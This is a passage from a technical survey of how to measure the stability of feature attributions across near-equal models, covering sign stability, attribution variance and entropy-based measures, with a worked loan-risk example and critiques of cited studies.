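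Their one detailed case also fits poorly with the interaction they suggest, in which income raises the predicted risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise. The applicant had an income of $92,000 and asked for a loan of the same amount, but income still lowered the predicted risk.

Pratama and Tseng are right that a statement about income for one applicant does not generalise to others, but they are wrong to use sign stability across applicants to test whether a claim about one applicant is supportable. Whether such a claim is supportable depends on whether other reasonable models would give that applicant the same sign. Their study does not show this, because it compares the five component models by global importance, which has no sign.

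Pratama and Tseng repeat this confusion when they explain a small language model's error. They gave the model the strongest attributions for the $92,000 applicant and asked it to write an explanation. The explanation listed the applicant's age, income and venture purpose as causes of the high risk, although all three had lowered it. Pratama and Tseng attribute the error partly to the unstable sign of income. This is a weak explanation, because that sign varies between applicants and the prompt already included the correct directions for this one. They also suggest that the model relied on common beliefs about credit, which seems more plausible.

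A feature's attributions can also have the same sign for most applicants within each model, even when the models disagree about every applicant. Suppose 5% of applicants have a previous default, and two linear models give it weights of +2 and −2 points. For applicants without a default, the first model's attribution is −0.1 and the second's is +0.1. Each model has the same sign for 95% of applicants, yet the two models have opposite signs for every applicant. To summarise sign stability over many applicants, one should therefore compute it for each applicant and then average, because pooling all the signs first would mix variation between applicants with variation between models.

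### Older statistics about signs

In the 1990s, economists debated whether to require every regression to agree on a coefficient's sign or to measure the share that agreed. Dozens of variables had shown a significant relation to countries' economic growth in at least one published regression, but the results depended on which other variables were included. Under Edward Leamer's extreme bounds test, a variable passed only if its coefficient kept the same sign in every regression, even after adding or subtracting two standard errors. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, applied the test to 59 variables, each in 30,856 regressions with different sets of other variables. Only the Confucian share of the population passed, and he regarded it as little more than a marker for the fast-growing East Asian economies. Investment in equipment failed, although its coefficient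 was significant in 99.97% of its regressions.

Sala-i-Martin argued that the test was too strict for almost any variable to pass. If the estimates can fall on both sides of zero, running enough regressions will eventually produce a change of sign. He replaced the test with the larger of the two shares of the coefficient's distribution on either side of zero, a number between 0.5 and 1. Of the 59 variables, 21 scored above 0.95. Equipment investment scored 1.000, and growth in the terms of trade scored 0.511.

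His measure is close to sign stability, but instead of counting signs, it takes from each regression the probability, given the standard error, that the coefficient is positive. An estimate just above zero therefore adds only slightly more than one half. The same idea could help with noisy attributions. If the explainer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the credit history column is 54% negative by this method, compared with 60% by counting signs.

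He also gave more weight to regressions that fitted the data better, which can let a few models dominate. The number of revolutions and coups scored 0.995 with these weights but 0.696 without them, and was significant in under 3% of its regressions. Near-equal models fit about equally well by definition, so equal weights are the natural choice for an attribution table.

Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, rejected this approach and argued that economists should start from one general model with all the variables and simplify it systematically, which their software did in a single run. Their objection partly applies to attributions too, because if the models are badly chosen, the share that agree on a sign reflects the choice of models. The objection is weaker when the members are equally accurate and there is no reason to prefer one.

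Statisticians have also studied how often an estimate has the wrong sign. In *Type S error rates for classical and Bayesian single and multiple comparison procedures*, Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000) describe a researcher who can confidently claim that a difference is positive, confidently claim that it is negative, or make no claim. A Type S error is a confident claim with the wrong sign. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) illustrate it with a study of 2,972 people, which reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research had mostly found effects of around 1 point, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference here to be well below that. If the true difference were 0.1 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign 46% of the time.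 If it were 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

Small ensembles can mislead in a way that resembles a Type S error. Suppose 60% of all retrained models would give a feature a positive attribution. All five members would agree on the sign in 8.8% of five-member ensembles, and in 12% of those the agreed sign would be negative. A rule that reports only unanimous signs would therefore sometimes report the minority direction. A Type S error, however, is a mistake about the true effect, whereas the reference here is only what most retrained models would do.

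The local false sign rate brings in zeros. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, defines it for an effect β as the smaller of two probabilities given the data:

$$\text{lfsr} = \min\bigl(P(\beta \ge 0),\ P(\beta \le 0)\bigr)$$

The local false sign rate is the chance that the best guess of an effect's sign, positive or negative, is wrong. In Stephens's example, the effect is negative with probability 0.95, zero with probability 0.03 and positive with probability 0.02. The best guess is negative, and the local false sign rate is 0.05, because a true zero would also make that guess wrong. *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage of Functional Effects* (2026) uses the same formula in work on how genetic variants affect gene activity. Replacing the probabilities with shares of members gives one minus the version of sign stability that counts zeros against both signs. For the ten sparse members above,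 it is 60%. But Stephens computes probabilities for one unknown true effect from data and assumptions about how large effects tend to be, while a share of members describes only the models.

His measure follows a suggestion by the statistician John Tukey. Tukey considered it pointless to ask whether an effect is exactly zero, since no two treatments ever have exactly equal effects, and proposed asking whether the evidence establishes the effect's sign. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* accepts that exact zeros are often implausible but recommends testing whether the effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. A dead zone applies the same idea to attributions. With a minimum of 1.5 points, for example, income and the debt ratio are positive in all five members, while credit history exceeds the minimum in only one.

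## Attribution variance: how far the values spread

Income has a positive attribution in all five rows of the attribution table, so its sign stability is 100%, but the attribution ranges from 4 to 12 points. A lender that tells applicants how much each factor mattered needs to know how widely these values spread, and attribution variance is the usual measure.

### Variance, covariance and trace

For one input and one feature j, attribution variance is the average squared distance of the members' attributions from their mean:

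$$s_j^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\phi_{mj}-\bar\phi_j\right)^2$$

The income column has a mean of 7 and deviations of 5, −3, −2, 1 and −1. Their squares add up to 40, so the variance is 8. The debt ratio also has a variance of 8, and credit history has 1.6. The variances are in squared percentage points, so their square roots, the standard deviations, are easier to interpret. These are 2.8 points for income and the debt ratio, and 1.3 for credit history.

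Dividing by M gives the variance across the models in the table, while dividing by M − 1 estimates the variance across all the models the same procedure might produce. The estimates are 10, 10 and 2. They are rough because there are only five members. If attributions are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for income's standard deviation runs from 1.9 to 9.1 points. With 60 members, it would run from 15% below the estimate to 22% above it. Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues found little improvement in their variance estimates beyond 60 models (*Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*).

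The variances do not show whether two features vary together. Their covariance does: it is the average product of the two features' deviations. The covariance matrix collects all of these values, with the variances on its diagonal:

| | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | −7.2 | −0.8 |
| Debt ratio | −7.2 | 8 | −0.8 |
| Credit history | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, is 17.6. It summarises the spread of a whole explanation in one number, and the variances can be added because every attribution has the same unit as the model's output. But the trace depends on how the features are defined. The attributions for income and the debt ratio have a correlation of −0.9 across the members, so when one is higher, the other is usually lower. Their sum has a variance of only 8 + 8 − 14.4 = 1.6. If the lender reported them as one factor,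 the trace would fall from 17.6 to 3.2. Most of the spread in this table therefore comes from differences in how the members divide attribution between two related features.

Ignoring covariances can also undermine a proof. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) considers explanations that list just enough top features to reach a fixed share of the total attribution. It proves that the length of the list rarely changes between runs if the sum of the listed features' variances is small enough. The proof assumes that the attributions are independent and always add up to 1. Both assumptions can hold only if the attributions never vary, because a fixed total makes each attribution equal to 1 minus the sum of the others.

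### Log-odds and probabilities

Like the width of a dead zone, a variance means little without its unit. The tree explainer in the SHAP software uses log-odds by default for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers, but probabilities for random forests from the scikit-learn library. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)). A small change in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1−p) times as much, so the same spread in log-odds corresponds to very different spreads in predicted risk:

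| Predicted risk | Variance in log-odds | Standard deviation in points | Variance in squared points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 35% | 0.16 | 9.1 | 83 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

A cut-off chosen for one scale therefore does not suit the other. A variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 10 percentage points on the probability scale. In log-odds, the same standard deviation is at most 2.5 percentage points, and only 0.5 points for an applicant with a predicted risk of 5%. Treating attributions as stable when their variance is below 0.01 would be lenient for a random forest and strict for a boosted model.

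The conversion in the table is approximate. Because the relation between log-odds and probability is curved, features that do not interact on one scale can interact on the other. A better way to get attributions in probabilities is to rerun the explainer on the probability output, which SHAP allows if the user supplies background data.

Ranks avoid the problem of units. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) converts each gene's attribution to a percentile rank and takes the standard deviation of that rank across training seeds. Zero means perfect stability, and unrelated rankings would give about 0.28. For groups of genes in one regulatory network, the median standard deviation was 0.09 to 0.11 with integrated gradients and 0.12 to 0.16 with DeepSHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks. However, ranks don't reflect the size of attributions, so two nearly equal attributions can swap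 places and add as much to the spread as two very different ones.

### Dividing by the mean

Large attributions usually vary more in absolute terms, and the linear formula given earlier shows why. If the members' weights have variance Var(w), the attribution variance is

$$s_j^2 = (x_j - E[X_j])^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_j)$$

The applicant in the example has an income one standard deviation below average. For someone two standard deviations below, every income attribution would double and the variance would rise from 8 to 32. For someone a tenth of a standard deviation below, the variance would be 0.08. The five models disagree equally about the weight of income in all three cases.

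The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, removes this effect. For income's attribution, it is 2.83/7 = 0.40 at all three incomes. The signal-to-noise ratio is the absolute value of the mean divided by the standard deviation, or 1 divided by the absolute value of the coefficient of variation.

| | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 8 | 0 |
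| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.40 | 0.35 | undefined |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0 |

The coefficient of variation is unstable when the mean is near zero. If member 3 gave credit history +2.1 instead of +2, the mean would be 0.02 and the coefficient 65. If it gave +1.9, the mean would be −0.02 and the coefficient −62. A change of 0.2 points in one attribution would therefore move the coefficient from a large positive value to a large negative one. The signal-to-noise ratio would hardly change, since it is close to zero in both cases. The ratio grows without limit only when the members nearly agree, which is less confusing.

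*Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) uses the coefficient of variation to combine an explanation and its uncertainty in one image, and treats higher values as more uncertain. It divides by the mean without taking the absolute value, so a feature with a negative mean gets a negative coefficient and looks more certain than any feature with a positive mean. The printed formula for the standard deviation also lacks the square root. Using it as printed would give income a coefficient of 8/7 = 1.14 instead of 0.40, and the coefficient would depend on the unit of the attributions.

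Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation, helps only if the spread grows with the size of the attribution. Explainer noise may not grow this way. If it adds a standard deviation of 0.5 points to every feature, a feature with a mean of 10 has a coefficient of 0.05 and a feature with a mean of 0.5 has a coefficient of 1. The second looks twenty times less stable, although both are uncertain by the same half point. The coefficient can also make a large spread look small, which is more serious for a lender. An attribution of 40 points with a standard deviation of 8 has a coefficient of only 0.2, yet 8 points could decide an application. It seems best to report the mean and the standard deviation together and to use ratios only for comparisons.

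### Outlying members

Squaring gives extreme members a lot of influence. In the income column, member 1 alone contributes 25 of the 40 units of squared deviation, and without it the variance would fall from 8 to 2.2. Larger tables have the same problem. Suppose ten members give a feature attributions of 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, and one of the fives becomes 35:

| | Original values | One value changed to 35 |
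|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.6 | 81.6 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Median absolute deviation | 1 | 1 |

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. By contrast, the range (the largest value minus the smallest) depends entirely on two members. It also grows with the number of members. For a normal distribution, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 5.0 with a hundred.

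The MAD can be zero even when the members disagree. Three of the five values for credit history are −1, so the median is −1 and the median distance from it is zero. The MAD is also zero whenever more than half of the members ignore a feature and give it exactly zero. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the values, fails less often, and is 2 points for credit history.

Box plots show the median and quartiles. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) use them in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* for a French language model that they retrained with different seeds to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They argue that when equally accurate models explain the same prediction differently, researchers must describe the distribution of explanations rather than just a single explanation.

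A robust measure of spread should be reported alongside the variance, not instead of it. An outlying member may come from a failed training run, but it may also be an accurate model that the lender could easily have deployed.

### Separating the effects of data and seeds

If members differ in both their training data and their seed, the law of total variance separates the two effects. For an attribution φ and a training dataset D,

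$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\phi \mid D)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[\phi \mid D]\bigr)$$

The first term is the average variance between seeds within a dataset. The second is the variance of the datasets' means. Suppose a lender trains two models on each of two datasets:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Dataset B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

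The variance within datasets is 0.01. The means, 0.2 and 0.6, each lie 0.2 from the overall mean of 0.4, so the variance between datasets is 0.04. The total is 0.05, which is also the variance of all four attributions. The difference between datasets accounts for 80% of the total, and trying more seeds on dataset A alone would not reveal it.

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) makes the same split for predictions, into data variability and procedural variability. In *UbiQTree*, Dubey, Anžel and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious and disputed split of SHAP variance into three components.

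The split requires at least two seeds per dataset, and the freight study by Balfaqih and Arief had only one. Using few seeds also makes the effect of the data look larger than it is. Even if the dataset had no effect, the mean over R seeds would still vary from one dataset to the next, with a variance of 1/R times the variance between seeds. Subtracting that amount from the variance of the means corrects the estimate of the effect of new datasets.

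Unlike variances, counts of unstable features do not add up in this way. The 63% that Caraker and colleagues attributed to the models in the breast cancer data is a share of feature pairs that crossed a threshold, so the share of variance could be quite different.

### Ranking features by size and spread

Xiang and colleagues use the spread across bootstrap models to rank features. A feature's score depends on how the sum of its absolute SHAP values over the inputs varies between models:

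$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

Here P₀ is the share of models in which the sum is zero, m is the median of the nonzero sums and s is the standard deviation. Since m²/s equals m times m/s, the score is the product of how often a feature is active, how strong it is and its signal-to-noise ratio, calculated with the median instead of the mean.

In the paper's simulation, 10 of 1,000 features were informative. The score put eight of them in the top 12, whether it was computed from 1,000 bootstrap models or only 10, although with 10 models the lowest-ranked informative feature fell from 85th place to 317th. A single SHAP run put five in the top 12 according to the paper's table (four according to its text) and gave the strongest feature a value of zero. This is good evidence against relying on one run, but weaker evidence for the formula, because the simulation does not include a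 plain average over the same 1,000 models, which might have done as well.

The claim that a few models are enough depends on a theorem that the sum of attributions is approximately normal if no single input dominates it and the attributions of different inputs are independent. Independence is implausible because all the attributions in one sum come from the same model. If that model never uses a feature, for example, the feature's attribution is zero for every input. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition also fails on the cancer data, which cover only 72 patients, and they estimate the distribution there without assuming normality.

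The score also does not depend on the signs of the attributions. In the example, the absolute attributions for credit history are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Their signal-to-noise ratio is 3.0, the highest of the three features, although the ratio for the signed attributions is zero. The strength factor would still rank credit history last. The score uses a median but is not fully robust, because one extreme model can inflate s.

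### Estimating the spread without retraining

Training a hundred models to explain one prediction takes a lot of computation. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead keep the trees fixed and calculate how far the attributions could move if the training data included a few more cases of unknown class. Suppose 30 of the 50 training cases in a leaf (an end point of a tree) are positive, so the leaf predicts 60%. Two more cases could lower this to 30/52, or 57.7%, or raise it to 32/52, or 61.5%. With the splits fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so an algorithm can find its lowest and highest possible values by adding the cases one at a time, each to the leaf where it has the most effect.

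For a patient whom one tree classified as non-diabetic, the absolute attribution with two added cases ranged from 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These intervals overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain. Both remain the top two, because their intervals lie well above that of the next feature, age, at 0.053 to 0.073.

To check the method, Zhu and colleagues retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded the range of every attribution. Within each explanation, they ranked the features by interval length and by bootstrap range, then compared the two rankings. Across four datasets, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only from 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The gap probably arises because retraining a single tree often changes its splits, which the method holds fixed, while a forest averages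 over many sets of splits.

The intervals thus help identify the least stable attributions in a forest. They do not estimate how large the variation is, because the rank correlation would be just as high if every interval were ten times too short. Part of the correlation may also arise because features with large attributions tend to have both longer intervals and wider bootstrap ranges.

### Reading the diagonal as a source of predictive uncertainty

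Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, used the covariance matrix to find which features, alone or in pairs, make the ensemble uncertain. This works because, when each member's attributions add up to its prediction, all the entries of the matrix add up to the variance of the predictions. SHAP attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value, so for SHAP the total is the variance of that difference.

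This identity explains some results that seem to conflict. For d features, the variance of the gap cannot exceed d times the trace, so members whose predictions differ widely must also have widely differing attributions. Shaikhina and colleagues selected the people in a census dataset for whom an ensemble's predictions varied most. With exact Shapley values for boosted trees, the average attribution variance was more than five times as high for these people as for everyone else. Much of that increase follows mathematically from the wider spread in predictions. But members can have widely differing attributions and still make the same prediction, because the differences can cancel out. In the lender's table, all five models predict 35% and the entries of the matrix add up to zero, but the trace is 17.6. Brunet and colleagues could therefore find almost no relation between uncertain predictions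 and disagreement about explanations on two of their datasets.

Bley and colleagues reduce the matrix to one number per feature, either by keeping only the diagonal or by summing each row, which splits each covariance equally between the two features involved. For the lender's table, the diagonal entries are 8, 8 and 1.6, while the row sums are all zero, which is correct because there is no predictive uncertainty to explain.

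The diagonal nevertheless did better in tests by Bley and colleagues. They replaced features in order of their estimated contribution to the uncertainty and measured how quickly the prediction variance fell. With ensembles of ten networks and layer-wise relevance propagation (a method that passes a network's output back through its layers to the inputs), the diagonal did better than the row sums on six of seven datasets. Bley and colleagues suggest that covariances are hard to assign to single features and are informative only close to the original input. In another test, they trained networks on photographs of faces without eyeglasses. When the networks were then shown faces with glasses, the diagonal correctly attributed the uncertainty to the glasses, and this effect shrank after further training on photographs that included them.

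In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) point out that this reading has two conditions: the attributions must add up to the prediction, and the explanation method must be linear, meaning that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. Exact SHAP values are linear, but independent sampling for each member adds noise unrelated to the models. On a wine-quality dataset, they computed the diagonal repeatedly for the same input, using variants of one network with randomly disabled units or connections. Between repetitions, the rankings of the 11 features correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 with three gradient-based or propagation methods, 0.12 to 0.13 with LIME and about 0.01 with sampled SHAP. The variances from sampled SHAP were also almost equal across the features, as one would expect if they mainly measured the explainer's noise.

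Using the same random samples for all members, as Brunet and colleagues did, should largely solve this problem for SHAP, because the estimates are then linear in the model's output. Schiller and colleagues also ran the replacement test, and the practically arbitrary rankings from sampled SHAP scored less than 10% worse than the repeatable ones. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that the diagonal identifies the true sources of uncertainty.

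## Explanation entropy: one name for several quantities

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution divides its probability among the possible outcomes and, unlike variance, ignores how far apart those outcomes are. Researchers have applied it to attributions in several ways and given the resulting quantities similar names. Depending on the version, a high value can mean that models disagree, that one explanation involves many features, or even that the attributions are nearly identical.

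### Shannon entropy

For K possible outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

where an outcome with zero probability contributes nothing. The entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K outcomes are equally likely. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, and the base-2 logarithm gives it in bits. One bit is 0.69 nats.

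In the lender's attribution table, income has the largest attribution in two of the five members and the debt ratio has the largest in three, so the entropy of the top feature is −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.67 nats. The signs for credit history also split two to three, so their entropy is the same. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) notes that dividing entropy by its maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The normalized entropy is 0.97 for the sign, which has two possible outcomes, and 0.61 for the top feature, which has three and therefore a higher maximum.

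The main versions differ in what the probabilities describe:

| Quantity | Source of the probabilities | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the sign or top feature | How many members give each outcome | The members disagree |
| Across-member entropy | The distribution of one feature's attribution over the members | The attribution takes many different values |
| Across-feature entropy | Each feature's share of one explanation's total absolute attribution | The explanation spreads its weight over many features |
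| Jensen-Shannon divergence | The same shares, compared between members | The members weight the features differently |

Attributions can also be used to explain entropy. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the entropy of a forecast among the features. In its rental forecasts, whether a day is a working day strongly affects the predicted number of rentals but not the uncertainty about the day as a whole. The reverse is true of the temperature at 6 a.m. These values explain why a forecast is uncertain, but they don't measure whether its explanation is stable.

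### Entropy of the signs

For images, LIME fits its linear model by hiding random sets of patches, called superpixels. A superpixel can therefore have a positive coefficient in one run and a negative one in the next, even for the same model and image. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, measure this with the entropy of the sign in bits:

$$H(\text{sign}) = -p_+\log_2 p_+ - p_-\log_2 p_-$$

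| Share with the most common sign | Sign entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 98% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0 |

For one feature, the entropy of the attribution's sign carries the same information as sign stability. Sets of features with the same average stability can still have different average entropies, because entropy changes slowly when stability is near 50% and quickly when it is near 100%. For example, two features with sign stabilities of 100% and 60% have an average entropy of 0.49 bits, while two features with 80% each have an average of 0.72 bits, although the average stability is 80% in both cases.

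Bora and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the coefficients (a kernel density estimate) and calculate sign entropy from the area on each side of zero, so the sizes of the coefficients matter as well as their signs. With a normal kernel and their rule for its width, income in the lender's table would have a sign entropy of 0.09 bits even though all five attributions are positive, because the values are so spread out that the curve extends slightly below zero.

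SLICE refits the linear model to 10,000 bootstrap samples, removes every superpixel with sign entropy above zero, and repeats this on the rest. It also hides superpixels by blurring them instead of blacking them out. Bora and colleagues tested it on 200 image-network pairs, with 20 runs each. Their consistency score multiplies one minus the average sign entropy by the average similarity of the rankings. SLICE scored significantly higher than LIME, but part of this gain is by construction, since removing superpixels whose signs change lowers the average sign entropy of the rest. Blurring alone gave almost the full improvement, and removal alone gave less.

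In *BELIEF*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2025) built sign entropy into the fitting itself. Their method uses a prior on the coefficients to penalise uncertain signs, and it drops features during optimisation. They report significantly better consistency and fidelity (how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour) than LIME and its earlier variants. Both were about the same as SLICE's, but the new method took significantly less time.

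Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME but disputed that it is more faithful, because LIME's explanations often overlapped better with the objects in the images. This overlap is not decisive, since a network may rely on the background, and a faithful explanation would then highlight the background.

Both methods address variation between runs of the explainer on one model, where a change of sign is mostly noise. Between near-equal models, a change of sign can reflect a real difference. Removing the features whose sign changes would make the explanation look more stable by hiding that disagreement.

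### How widely one explanation spreads its weight

Across-feature entropy comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, who call it complexity. They argue that people can't process much information at once, so an explanation that relies on a few features is easier to understand. For member m, the share of feature j and the entropy of the shares are

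$$p_{mj} = \frac{|\phi_{mj}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\phi_{mi}|}, \qquad H_m = -\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{mj}\ln p_{mj}$$

The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the weight and ln d if all d features have equal weight. For the lender's table, the maximum is ln 3 = 1.10:

| Member | Income | Debt ratio | Credit history | Across-feature entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 24% | 6% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 24% | 71% | 6% | 0.75 |
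| 3 | 33% | 53% | 13% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 53% | 40% | 7% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 35% | 59% | 6% | 0.85 |

Because the maximum entropy grows with the number of features, raw values are hard to compare across datasets. In *TriGuard*, Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana (2025) use the entropy of integrated gradients as one of several safety tests for image classifiers. Their small convolutional network scored 5.13 on handwritten digits, 6.06 on pictures of clothing and 7.40 on CIFAR-10 colour photographs. They attribute the higher CIFAR-10 scores to more complex images. But each photograph has 3,072 input values and each of the other images has 784, so the maximum is 8.03 for the photographs and 6.66 for the others. As shares of the maximum, the scores are 77%, 91% and 92%, so clothing and photographs are nearly equal. The low score for digits may partly reflect their black backgrounds, which get zero attribution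 when the reference image is also black.

TriGuard measures stability separately with a drift score, which is the distance between two explanations of the same image by the same network, one using a black reference image and the other a blurred copy of the image. The score therefore measures sensitivity to a setting of the explainer and does not compare models. Across the networks and datasets, entropy and drift had a correlation of −0.22, so networks with more diffuse attributions tended to have slightly lower drift. This is the opposite of what Mahato and colleagues suggest, which is that more focused attributions may be slightly more stable.

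They also trained networks with a penalty on the entropy of the input gradients, which should concentrate the attributions. As they increased the penalty for the small network on digits, drift fell from 16.64 to 1.73, but attribution entropy rose from 4.47 to 5.29. Attribution entropy may have risen because the penalty applies to the gradient of the training loss at the image, while attribution entropy is calculated from integrated gradients along a whole path.

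The fall in drift is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives a drift of 2.93 for the same network and dataset without the penalty. If the two figures come from different training runs, retraining alone changed the drift by almost 14. The paper's main results cover twelve combinations of network and dataset, each with and without the penalty. With the penalty, drift fell in six combinations and rose in the other six, by at most about 6 either way. Entropy moved in the same direction as drift in six combinations and in the opposite direction in the other six. These results don't support using across-feature entropy in place of a stability measure.

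Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, show that two entropies of the same attribution maps can rank attribution methods in opposite orders. They convert each map to a greyscale image, then compute across-feature entropy from each pixel's share of the total brightness and histogram entropy from the share of pixels at each grey level. For ResNet101, across-feature entropy was slightly lower for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, than for a guided version of integrated gradients (0.9968 against 0.9980 of the maximum). Histogram entropy was much higher for SmoothGrad (6.7 against 4.6 bits). The same reversal occurred in all six networks.

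Four of the six explanation methods always scored above 0.996 on the first measure. The conversion to grey is a likely reason. If negative attributions become dark pixels and positive ones bright pixels, an attribution of zero becomes middle grey and most pixels have similar shares. The definition by Bhatt and colleagues uses absolute attributions, so it gives a zero attribution no share.

Neither entropy tracked noise well. Across 36 combinations of network and explanation method, rank correlations with two estimates of the noise in the maps were 0.65 to 0.66 for across-feature entropy and 0.55 to 0.56 for histogram entropy. Excluding the method that Myana and colleagues propose lowered these to about 0.4 and 0.3. The noise estimates correlated at 0.91 to 0.93 with two measures of how much the maps change when the image changes slightly. Both entropies depend only on a map's values, not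 their positions, so scrambling its pixels would turn it into noise without changing either entropy.

### Measuring disagreement with Jensen-Shannon divergence

As with the scrambled map, the first two members in the lender's table have the same across-feature entropy (0.75), even though one gives most of the weight to income and the other to the debt ratio. Across-feature entropy is calculated separately for each explanation, so averaging it over the members cannot show whether they agree.

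Bhatt and colleagues give an example that leads to a better measure. Two explanations with attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two features. They see this increase as a problem with averaging explanations, but it can also measure disagreement, because it occurs only when the explanations give weight to different features.

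To make this precise, suppose someone picks a member at random and then picks a feature with probability equal to its share in that member's explanation. If $\bar p_j$ is the average share of feature j over the members, the entropy of the chosen feature is $H(\bar p)$. For someone who knows which member was picked, the remaining entropy is on average the mean of the $H_m$. The difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

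$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H_m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{mj}\ln\frac{p_{mj}}{\bar p_j}$$

The second form follows because $\bar p_j$ is the mean of the $p_{mj}$. Its inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one member's shares from the average shares, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. The total is therefore zero only if all members have the same shares, and it reaches its maximum of ln M when no two members give weight to the same feature.

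| Members | Average entropy | Entropy of the average shares | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each with all its weight on a different feature | 0 | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Two, both with an even split between two features | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0 |
| Members 1 and 2 of the lender's table | 0.753 | 0.876 | 0.123 |
| All five members of the lender's table | 0.841 | 0.906 | 0.065 |

Average entropy measures how diffuse the attributions are, not how well they agree. It is as low as possible for the first pair, which disagrees completely, and as high as possible for the second, which agrees perfectly.

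Machine learning researchers make the same split for predictions. *probly* (2026), for example, averages the class probabilities of ten networks and divides the entropy of the average into an aleatoric part, due to randomness in the outcome, and an epistemic part, due to uncertainty about the model. If two networks are certain of different classes, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. It is entirely aleatoric if both networks give each class 50%. For attributions, the shares replace the class probabilities.

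The shares must be computed before averaging. For example, two members with attributions (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have an entropy of ln 2, but their average attribution, (1, 0), has an entropy of 0. Using the entropy of that average would give a divergence of −ln 2, but a measure of disagreement cannot be negative. Averaging the shares instead gives a divergence of 0.

A divergence of zero is not satisfactory here either, because the members disagree on the sign of the second feature. Splitting each feature into a positive and a negative entry before computing the shares fixes this. It raises the divergence for this pair to 0.35, and for the lender's five members from 0.065 to 0.117, because credit history changes sign between members. The shares still do not depend on the total size of the attributions, so members with attributions (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a divergence of zero.

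When the members roughly agree, the divergence is close to a weighted sum of variances:

$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_j)}{\bar p_j}$$

For the lender's five members, this also gives 0.065. The divergence has the advantage of a fixed maximum, but it helps to check which version a paper reports. SciPy's Jensen-Shannon function returns the square root of the divergence, which is 0.35 for members 1 and 2 instead of 0.123.

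### Estimating across-member entropy

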